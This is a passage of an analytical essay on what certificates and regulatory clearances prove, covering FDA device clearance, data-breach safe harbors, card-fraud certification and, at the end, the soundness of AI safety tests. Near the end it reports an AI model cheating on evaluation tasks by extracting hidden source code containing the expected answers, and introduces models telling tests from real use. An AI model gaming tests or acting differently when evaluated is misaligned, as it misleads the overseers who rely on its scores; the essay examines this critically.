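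A fair test of the two pathways would compare similar devices that went through different ones. Few such devices exist, because a device's pathway depends largely on its risk.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A fault that nobody reports leads to no recall, and a recall's category can understate the harm. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists the hip recall in Class 2, the middle category, so studies that count only the most serious category would miss it.

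Comparisons within the cleared group avoid some of these problems. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations (2023)* examined devices with recalls in the most serious category between 2017 and 2021. Researchers could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, of which 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had such a recall. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as devices descended from matched predicates without one. The new device may have the same fault as the old one, or both may belong to a type that is hard to make safe. Either way, a buyer has good reason to look up the predicate's recall history.

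Requiring stronger evidence before sale would not reveal every problem with a device. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes a study of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval. Most characteristics of the devices and their studies did not predict recalls, and the researchers concluded that monitoring after sale was critical.

### Medical devices that use AI

Nearly all AI-enabled devices come to market through 510(k) clearance, and most of them help radiologists interpret images. Counts of how many have been clinically tested differ widely because researchers define clinical testing differently.

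Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024 in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and no study for 218 (24%), and the information was missing for the other 180. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a much stricter count, limited to devices tested on patient outcomes. A study can show that software marks tumors correctly on stored scans without showing that patients live longer or avoid needless surgery.

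Manufacturers had recalled 43 of Ren's 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but much of the gap may have other causes. For example, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model of one-year recall risk for a typical radiology device with no safety reports, and estimated the risk at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, mostly overlap. The researchers also counted an 80% probability of higher risk as sufficient evidence of an association, which is a lenient threshold.

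Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people notice and report faults.

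The same study found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for cleared devices generally. Many AI devices are recent and have had time only for early recalls, which inflates this figure. The study's survival estimates, which correct for this, still indicate that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years are recalled in the first year.

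None of this shows that AI devices are worse than others. Dubin and colleagues found recalls for 16% of all radiology devices, a higher share than in either study of AI devices, though they followed many of those devices for longer. Among the 13 recalled AI devices with a clinical study, information about the study's design was available for only 4, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. A hospital considering an AI device can ask for the clinical study and check whether it included patients and scanners like its own.

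### What people take clearance to mean

The FDA referred DePuy to a regulation, 21 CFR 807.97, in both of its letters clearing the ASR hips. Under that regulation, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A manufacturer that gives the impression that clearance is official approval is misbranding its device, which is illegal.

The rule governs only how manufacturers describe their products, and even specialists blur the distinction between clearance and approval. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* has "approved" in its title, although most of the devices it covers were cleared. Dubin and colleagues, whose whole paper is about the difference between the two routes, refer at one point to "510(k) approval".

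Redberg told UCSF that many patients and even physicians don't know how many devices are sold without clinical data. A survey of American internists, cardiologists and oncologists supports her opinion. *Physicians' Perspectives on FDA Regulation of Drugs and Medical Devices* (Dhruva et al., 2024) reports that 17% of them claimed at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves devices, compared with 41% for drugs. The doctors rated their own knowledge, and the survey concerned high-risk devices, so it doesn't show what they would infer from the word "cleared".

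The best-known experiment, Schwartz and Woloshin's *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), is about drugs. It found that 39% of American adults believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Adding a short explanation of the uncertainties led more participants to choose the drug with better evidence. These percentages cannot be applied to devices, because people may know less about device regulation or expect less of a device than of a drug. There seems to be no equivalent experiment in which patients or doctors see the same device described as "cleared", "approved" or neither.

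### Whether a jury may hear about clearance

The difference between clearance and approval matters most when an injured patient sues. Federal law forbids states to impose device requirements that differ from federal ones, and manufacturers have argued that a jury's verdict can be such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a cleared pacemaker that had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The Supreme Court rejected Medtronic's defense that federal law barred her claim of defective design. The FDA had found only that the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device. It had not required any particular design, so a verdict against the design would not contradict a federal requirement. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a submission for clearance, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

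The court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had premarket approval, so the FDA had reviewed its design for safety, and the manufacturer could not make changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. The court therefore blocked claims that state law required a safer device. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

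The manufacturer of a cleared device must therefore defend it before a jury, and it usually wants to tell the jury about the clearance. Courts disagree about whether to allow this, as two cases against the manufacturer C. R. Bard show. In both, the court applied Georgia law, which treats compliance with federal rules as relevant but not conclusive evidence that a design was reasonable.

Donna Cisson sued over a pelvic mesh. The trial judge excluded evidence that the FDA had cleared the device, and the jury awarded her $2 million. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2016. The courts reasoned that clearance shows little about safety because it concerns equivalence to an earlier device. Explaining this to jurors would have required hours of testimony about FDA procedure, and they might still have concluded that compliance proved the mesh was safe.

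Sheri Booker sued Bard after its filter, a small metal cage in a large vein that catches blood clots, broke inside her. In 2018 the judge in Arizona let the jury hear about the filter's FDA clearance because many of the disputed events took place during the FDA's review, and he thought omitting it would confuse jurors. Booker's lawyers could explain how little clearance establishes, and he could instruct the jury about its limits. The jury rejected the claims about the filter's design but found that Bard had negligently failed to warn of its risks, and Booker won $3.6 million.

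The Arizona approach has one advantage, because jurors who hear nothing about the FDA may assume that it tested the device and found it safe, and nobody will correct them. But the mesh courts are right that clearance is weak evidence of safety, and a jury could easily give it too much weight.

Whether courts should admit evidence of clearance depends mainly on whether jurors can understand its limits once someone explains them. Researchers could test this by giving mock juries the same case with no mention of the FDA, with a statement that the agency had cleared the device, or with that statement and an explanation of the limits. If the explanation removed most of the statement's effect, courts would have little reason to exclude the evidence.

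## What a certificate is worth in court

A defendant sued over a breach or an injury will usually want to show the court any certificate it holds. American courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence, so a jury can still find that a reasonable person would have done more. The Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of case law, applies the same rule to defendants who obeyed a statute and to those who followed the custom of their trade.

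The best-known case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs heard warnings on the radio and took shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver. Hardly any tug owners supplied one then. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

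The same reasoning could apply to Heartland, the breached payment processor. A court could have found it careless for not encrypting card data on private networks, even though the card standard did not require encryption there. Legislators can give compliance more weight, as Congress did for medical devices with premarket approval.

How much a certificate helps also depends on whether the defendant wants to prove that it took care or that its system was secure. Lawyers can easily confuse these claims. Suppose a shop pays an approved scanning service, fixes everything the service reports and gets its pass, but the scan missed a serious fault. The pass is decent evidence that the shop took care, even if the scan was poor, unless the shop knew about the fault or went looking for a lenient scanner. It is much weaker evidence that the website was secure, because its strength here depends on the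 scan's false-pass rate.

### Whether compliance should count for more

The main argument for a stronger defense is predictability. A firm that must be "reasonable" may learn what that means only after a breach, when everyone can see which weakness the attacker used. This problem arose in the FTC's case against LabMD, a medical laboratory it accused of poor data security. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's order. According to *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, the court objected that the FTC had not specified which measures LabMD had failed to take or would now have to take.

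Defenders of compliance also argue that specialists are better than juries at deciding what good security requires. And some breaches involve little or no fault. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, discusses an attack through a previously unknown flaw in a supplier's software. People sued the supplier's customers, but the firm finds it hard to see how those customers were negligent.

The main objection to making compliance a complete defense is that standards can be weak or out of date, and a firm with such a defense has little reason to exceed them. In a later case, Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a firm that already meets its standard could spend $50,000 a year on encryption, which would cut its yearly chance of a breach from 3% to 1%. A breach would cost its customers $5 million, so the encryption would prevent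 $100,000 of expected harm a year, twice what it costs. The firm has good reason to buy it if it must compensate its customers, but if compliance protects it from all such claims, the customers bear the loss and the encryption saves the firm no damages.

The incentive has the opposite effect on a firm with almost no security. If such a firm adopts a standard to get the legal defense, and the standard cuts its risk from 10% to 5%, that gain outweighs the loss from two firms that decide against the encryption. A safe harbor could therefore reduce breaches overall even with a mediocre standard. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

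Two attempts to limit cybersecurity liability in Florida have failed. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill to protect firms and local governments that substantially complied with certain security standards. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that helped write the bill and expected it to become law, defended it in *Florida Legislature Passes Data Breach Immunity Legislation* as a response to "questionable data breach class action lawsuits". Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, fearing weaker data protection and less recourse for consumers, according to The Capitolist's *Florida cybersecurity liability bill vetoed over data protection concerns*. Mondaq's *Florida's Renewed Push for Cyber Litigation Reform* describes a narrower bill two years later, which would have created a presumption against liability in certain class actions. It died in committee on March 13, 2026, as did an identical bill in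 the other chamber, according to the legislature's record of *CS/HB 635* (2026).

Predictability is a good reason for lawmakers to state clearly what firms must do, but a weaker reason to excuse every firm that complies, because even a clear standard can miss the most likely attacks.

### Safe harbors in eight states

A safe harbor is a statute that reduces or removes liability for those who follow a named standard. Ohio passed the first one for data breaches in 2018. The table combines the text of the Ohio and Texas statutes with comparisons from Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) and National Law Review's *Incident Response Defenses* (2025). NIST is the US government's standards institute, and CIS, the Center for Internet Security, is a nonprofit that publishes a list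 of security controls.

| State | Who can use it | Accepted frameworks | What the firm must prove | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Businesses that handle personal information | NIST, FedRAMP, CIS or ISO 27000; certain federal rules for firms subject to them; PCI DSS only together with another framework | It created, maintained and complied with a written program that reasonably conforms | Defense to tort claims that poor security led to the breach |
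| Utah | Any person or organization | Much the same as Ohio, or the firm's own reasonable program | The program was in place at the time of the breach, and the firm reasonably complied with it | Defense to claims about security, and about response and notification if the firm followed its protocols |
| Connecticut | Businesses that handle personal information | Industry frameworks such as NIST's, or applicable federal rules | It created, maintained and complied with a conforming written program | No punitive damages in tort, except for gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct |
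| Iowa | Businesses that handle personal information | Industry frameworks such as NIST's, or applicable federal rules | As in Ohio, and it spends at least its "maximum probable loss" on the program | Defense to tort claims |
| Tennessee | Private organizations | None | Nothing; the plaintiffs must prove gross negligence or willful and wanton misconduct | No liability in class actions without that proof |
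| Oklahoma | Anyone who holds computerized personal information | None; "reasonable safeguards" | It used such safeguards and gave proper notice of the breach | No civil penalties, and a defense to civil suits under the state's breach notification act |
| Oregon | Businesses | None required; "reasonable" measures | It used such measures | Defense to some breach claims |
| Texas | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Ohio's frameworks, plus HITRUST, SOC 2, the Secure Controls Framework and similar ones; PCI DSS where it applies | It had implemented and maintained a conforming program at the time of the breach | No exemplary damages |

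Oklahoma has a separate law for hospitals, which Locke Lord's *More Safe Harbor Protections* (2023) describes as largely following the Ohio model. Oregon's place in the table is less certain, because Crowell & Moring do not list it. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 241* (2025) resembles Tennessee's law.

No statute in the table protects a firm simply for holding a certificate. Ohio's and Texas's laws concern the firm's security program, so a certificate is only evidence about that program. Some of the accepted frameworks have no official certificate. NIST, for example, doesn't certify firms against its Cybersecurity Framework, so a firm that follows it has to prove this another way.

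The statutes also treat very different frameworks as equivalent. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the standards on Ohio's list vary in complexity and in how hard they are to implement. A company that wants the defense has a reason to choose the easiest. Texas accepts the "Service Organization Control Type 2 Framework", which presumably means SOC 2. But companies choose their own controls for SOC 2, so the statute leaves unclear what a program has to conform to.

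The strangest of the conditions is Iowa's rule that a firm must spend at least as much as its probable loss. The rule is less harsh than it sounds, because Iowa defines that loss as the possible damage multiplied by its probability. A firm with a 2% chance of a $5 million loss would need to spend $100,000. The law firm Quinn Emanuel still thinks the rule will make the law much less useful, since a firm with $5 million in probable losses would have to spend at least $5 million.

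Nevada, which is not in the table, gives the card standard the most weight. According to Crowell & Moring, a business there that accepts payment cards and complies with PCI DSS is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. The law would protect firms like Heartland if "complies" means passing an assessment, but almost no breached firm would qualify if it means meeting every requirement at the time of the breach, judging by Visa's reviews. Ohio partly avoids this problem by requiring only that the program "reasonably" conform.

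### How courts have applied these laws, and what changed in 2026

No firm seems to have won a published decision with the Ohio defense, although the law has been in force since November 2018. The comparisons by Quinn Emanuel and Crowell & Moring cite no ruling under any of these statutes. One reason may be that the defense is hard to establish early in a case. KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* explains that the firm has the burden of proof and that reasonable conformity is usually a question of fact. Firms often settle large breach cases before a court reaches such questions, so the effect of these laws on settlements is also unknown.

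In April 2026, Crowell & Moring named Oklahoma's law as the most recent of these. It took effect on January 1, 2026, but the state legislature passed it in 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), a bill, would set up a working group to write voluntary security practices for telecom carriers and create a network of independent assessors to certify that carriers had adopted and were maintaining them. One of the group's two chairs would come from its industry members. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that certification would be optional. In November the privacy group EPIC objected, in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, that the bill would limit both companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them.

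A health care bill would reduce regulators' penalties for organizations that follow recognized security practices, but it does not address patients' lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the bill 22 to 1 in February.

### One breach in Ohio and Texas

Larkfield Billing is an invented company that handles payments for dental practices. It has 140 employees and offices in Ohio and Texas. On March 1, 2026, it received an ISO 27001 certificate for its billing system. Its written security program requires staff to close departing employees' accounts within a day and review login records every week.

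On August 1 an intruder used the account of someone who had left five weeks earlier and copied patients' financial records. Nobody had reviewed the login records since June. Patients sued for negligence in both states, over losses of $3 million in each.

Ohio accepts the ISO 27000 family, which includes this standard, so the certificate is useful evidence that Larkfield had a conforming program in March. But the Ohio Revised Code also requires the firm to "maintain, and comply with" its program. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* interprets this as applying at the time of the breach, though the Code does not specify a date. That is the only sensible reading, since a firm could otherwise drop its program the day after the audit and keep the defense.

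A certificate from March can't show what Larkfield's staff did in July. Suppose, as in the earlier payment card example, that a certified firm has a 5% chance each month of letting some control lapse and doesn't repair it. Its chance of still complying after five months is 77%. But the court also knows that a breach happened, and lapsed firms are more likely to be breached. If they are five times as likely to be breached as compliant firms, the chance that Larkfield was still complying falls to 41%. A defendant who must prove compliance on the balance of probabilities needs more than 50%, so on these assumptions the certificate alone would not be enough, even if the March audit was perfect.

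Larkfield would need dated records from the weeks before the breach, such as requests to close accounts and signed log reviews, but here those records would hurt its case. One account closed late might not matter much, although Ohio's law requires a firm to "comply" with its program, while Utah's requires only that it "reasonably" comply. A judge would find it harder to overlook two months without any log reviews.

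Texas's *S.B. No. 2610* (2025) requires a firm to demonstrate that it had implemented and maintained its cybersecurity program "at the time of the breach". The required program depends on the firm's size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need simplified measures such as password policies and staff training, and firms with 20 to 99 need a basic set of CIS controls. Larkfield, with 140 employees, must comply with a full framework. In *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon expects plaintiffs to argue that this means complying with 100% of the framework.

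The table shows what Larkfield could owe for negligence if the patients prove their case.

| | Safe harbor applies | Safe harbor does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $0 | $3 million |
| Texas | $3 million | $3 million, plus up to $6 million in exemplary damages if the patients prove gross negligence |

In the Texas column, the patients' losses are assumed to be all economic, in which case state law caps exemplary damages at twice those losses. To win exemplary damages, patients would need clear and convincing evidence of fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a unanimous jury. The safe harbor therefore matters only to a firm that was at least grossly negligent yet maintained a conforming program, and such firms must be rare. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that represents defendants, says exemplary damages are rarely at issue in breach cases anyway.

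Under the Texas bill, patients can still sue small firms for everything they lost. The bill's sponsor therefore overstates its protection in saying that it would protect these firms from "punitive lawsuits", a statement reproduced in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

Even in Ohio, the defense would not cover contract or statutory claims, as *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis of the Ohio law, notes. If Larkfield had promised the dental practices a certain level of security, they could still sue it for breach of contract. If the defense fails, Larkfield can still offer its certificate as ordinary evidence of care, but the jury will also learn about the missing log reviews.

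### Wyndham and LifeLock

State safe harbors also don't stop federal regulators. The FTC treats a failure to take reasonable security measures as an unfair business practice, and it defended this position in court against the hotel company Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times.

Wyndham settled in December 2015, and the settlement relied partly on annual audits against the card standard. The FTC soon had to explain why such an audit had not protected LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft. An earlier FTC order required LifeLock to maintain a comprehensive security program, and the agency accused it of violating that order and falsely advertising its security. LifeLock agreed to pay $100 million, including $68 million for customers in a class action, according to the lawyers Millar and Marshall.

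Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against the settlement. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2015), she argued that reputable third parties had certified LifeLock's compliance with PCI DSS and other standards. In her view, the FTC lacked the "clear and convincing evidence" it needed to show that LifeLock had violated the order. She also pointed to the Wyndham settlement as a sign that the FTC itself valued such certifications.

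The three commissioners in the majority replied in the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* that PCI DSS certification is "insufficient in and of itself" to establish reasonable security. They noted that the Wyndham order added several requirements to the card standard. Wyndham's auditor had to certify that the company treated its franchisees' networks as untrusted, since the hackers had got in through them. The auditor also had to certify that Wyndham followed a formal process for assessing risks and that the auditor was independent. If Wyndham obtained all these certifications, the order would treat its security program as compliant, so the FTC was willing to rely on an audit, but only one whose scope it had set.

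The majority and Ohlhausen disagreed less than it seemed. The majority called a PCI DSS certification "an important consideration", as quoted in Mondaq's *Marketing and Data Security Practices*, and Ohlhausen did not claim that it settled the matter. They disagreed about whether the FTC's other evidence was strong enough to outweigh the certification. Outsiders can't judge that, because the FTC filed its contempt motion under seal to protect LifeLock's confidential information.

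The majority was right about the general rule, because the trial with planted faults showed that a shop can pass an approved scan and still be insecure. Ohlhausen's demand is also fair. A regulator that wants a court to discount a certificate should be able to name the fault and either explain why the assessor missed it or show that it arose after the assessment.

### The missing reports in card-fraud disputes

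In British disputes over card fraud, banks use a certificate to argue that the system was secure and the customer must therefore be at fault. This is a stronger claim than that the bank took care. It depends on how good the test was, which a court can't judge without reports that banks often withhold.

Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a terminal model resists tapping, and then learns that it passed evaluation. If the evaluation passes 95% of sound models and only 10% of unsound ones, the judge should become 90% confident. If nobody knows how many unsound models it passes, the earlier estimate for such a test supports only 64% confidence. A bank that presents the second kind of certificate as if it were the first could easily win a case that it should lose. Even proof that nobody can tap the terminal wouldn't show that the customer was at fault, because a thief may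 have got the PIN somewhere else.

Murdoch and colleagues trace the secrecy to a military setting in which it made sense. The Ware Report assumed that one agency was responsible for a system and its certification, so no outsider needed the certification report. In payment systems, however, banks, card companies, manufacturers and customers share responsibility, and when fraud occurs one of them has to take the blame. Visa and MasterCard run certification schemes that, unlike Common Criteria, check some aspects of how firms install equipment, but they don't publish the procedures or the results.

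Under British payment rules, a bank must prove that its system authenticated a payment and that no technical fault affected it if the customer denies authorizing it. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to show that the customer authorized the payment or was grossly negligent. But a court can only apply these rules properly if it can examine the evidence that the system worked.

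For a disputed payment, the court and the customer's expert would need answers to these questions:

- Which hardware and software did the laboratory test, and does the terminal in the shop match it?
- Which attacks did the laboratory try, for how long, and with what equipment?
- How often does this kind of evaluation pass terminals with known faults, and how often do two laboratories reach the same verdict?
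- Has anyone broken into this model since the evaluation, and what did the manufacturer change?
- Did any government body or other independent party review the laboratory's work?

The customer's expert needs the full report to check the answers. Banks may reasonably worry that publishing it would help criminals, but a court can order the expert to keep it confidential. If the bank still refuses to disclose it, the judge should give the certificate little weight. For the i3300, asking the fifth question alone would have revealed that no certifying authority had reviewed the evaluation.

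### Applying the Daubert factors to a certificate

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested several factors, including whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. In 1999 the court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts. A 2023 change to the federal rules made clear that the party offering the expert must show the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

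The table applies the factors to the evaluation of the i3300 and to the card industry's website scans.

| Factor | Evaluation of the i3300 | Website scans |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | No published trial with known faults, though researchers later defeated the terminal | Yes, in the 2019 trial on a shop with 35 planted faults |
| How often is it wrong? | Unknown | Approved services passed the shop with 7 to 18 of the 29 detectable faults still present |
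| Have other specialists reviewed published work on it? | The laboratory's report is secret | Researchers published the trial, but withheld the services' names |
| Do standards control how testers use it? | Yes, but no authority checked that the laboratory followed them | Yes, but most of the services in the trial broke them |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Banks accepted it, which is not the same thing | Banks and card companies accept it, with the same reservation |

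Commercial acceptance is the weakest support here, because banks can accept a test for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The test may be cheap, for example, or may shift the cost of fraud to someone else.

The website scans do better on these factors than the terminal evaluation, even though the trial found them to be poor. This is reasonable because an expert with a measured error rate can tell the jury how little a pass means, whereas an expert defending the terminal evaluation can offer only an opinion. But the expert relying on the trial would have to explain why results from a small study in 2019 apply to the scan in dispute.

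The *Daubert* factors don't protect against every misleading certificate, because they apply to expert testimony and a firm may be able to introduce a certificate as a business record without calling an expert. The other side then has to object or call its own expert to explain the test's limits. *Daubert* also isn't binding in British courts or in some American states, although the same questions would be useful there.

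An opposing expert who can't get the laboratory's report can sometimes test the product instead. The researchers who defeated the i3300 could repeat the attack in front of a judge, which would be stronger evidence about that terminal than any argument about how its evaluators worked.

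## Whether AI safety tests are sound enough to certify against

AI developers publish test results with each new model, and anyone who wanted to certify a model would have to start from tests like these. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as repair software or solve a mathematics problem. A test of safe behavior measures how the model tends to act when it could cause harm, for example by deceiving its user. OpenAI made a claim about behavior, which a mathematics score cannot support, when it launched GPT-6 Astra, called it "our most aligned model" and told users they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence.

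Capability tests also matter for safety, but in these tests a low score is the reassuring result. If a model can't plan a cyberattack, it hardly matters whether it would try to. Anything that makes a model look less capable than it is can therefore produce a false pass.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. To play them, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it each turn and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

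| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The adapter score is more relevant to assessing danger, because customers can use those features too.

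OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after a similar change to its harness. Readers easily lose track of which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores for each model.

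The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
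|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other models.

ARC Prize and METR were measuring ability, not certifying safety, and a model that is good at puzzles or long software tasks may be safe or dangerous. But suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70% on ARC-AGI-3 or has a time horizon above 24 hours. Astra would be exempt from the first rule with one harness but not with the other. Sol would be exempt from the second only if cheating counted as failure, and even then its uncertainty interval extends well past 24 hours. A regulator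 setting a pass mark therefore has to specify the harness, the reasoning effort, how cheating is treated, and what happens when the uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

With those details fixed, different testers can get the same result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. The center used OpenAI's own agent software and documented the hardware it used, which can also affect scores. However, many of the test's tasks turned out to be faulty.

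### Errors in the tests themselves

SWE-bench Pro and its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, take their tasks from the history of real software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI funded.

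| Test | Items in the set | Items examined closely | Faulty items | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 286 | 200 or 249 | At least 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | All | 147 | 42% |

The error rate usually quoted for SWE-bench Verified, 59.4%, applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI chose these problems because an earlier model, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so their error rate is unknown.

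Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct work. One problem was to write a program that reads a certain kind of annotation in code. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

Other faults raised scores. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so those problems must have been in its training data. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible.

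OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the advice after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. By the engineers' count, 9.4% of all the tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

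The best model had passed 587 of the tasks, or 80.3%. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Some of those solutions may have been good, but it's impossible to tell which from the score.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, most of which were unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these make up 42% of the problems, but some may have had only lesser errors.

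None of these tests measures dangerous abilities, although OpenAI says that tracking coding ability is part of its safety framework. The same faults would be worse in a test of hacking, because a model would look safer than it is if the hidden tests rejected a working attack for taking an unexpected route. The audits also count in these tests' favor, since a buyer now knows roughly how bad the errors were, while most AI tests have no published audit.

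### What "harmless" means in a score

Even a test with no errors can measure the wrong thing. A model might score well on a test of harmlessness by refusing every question that contains an alarming word. Researchers call the match between a test and the quality it is meant to measure "construct validity".

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half of the definitions the papers offered were contested, a problem the review singles out as common in alignment tests, which cover qualities such as harmlessness.

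These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so they don't cover the newest safety tests.

The missing uncertainty estimates matter most when a score is near the pass mark. Suppose a model must behave well in at least 90% of cases and does so in 92 of 100 tests. Its true rate could be from about 85% to 96%, so it may have passed by luck.

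*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies an established check of construct validity to AI. Scores on different tests of the same quality should rise and fall together, and they should follow scores on tests of other qualities less closely. The privacy measures that Listokin compared for website seals correlated poorly with one another. Before anyone certifies a model as honest, it would be worth checking whether several honesty tests rank models in the same order.

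### Models that can tell a test from real use

A certificate of safe behavior gives little assurance about how a model will act with customers if the model acts differently during tests. To behave differently, the model must first be able to tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

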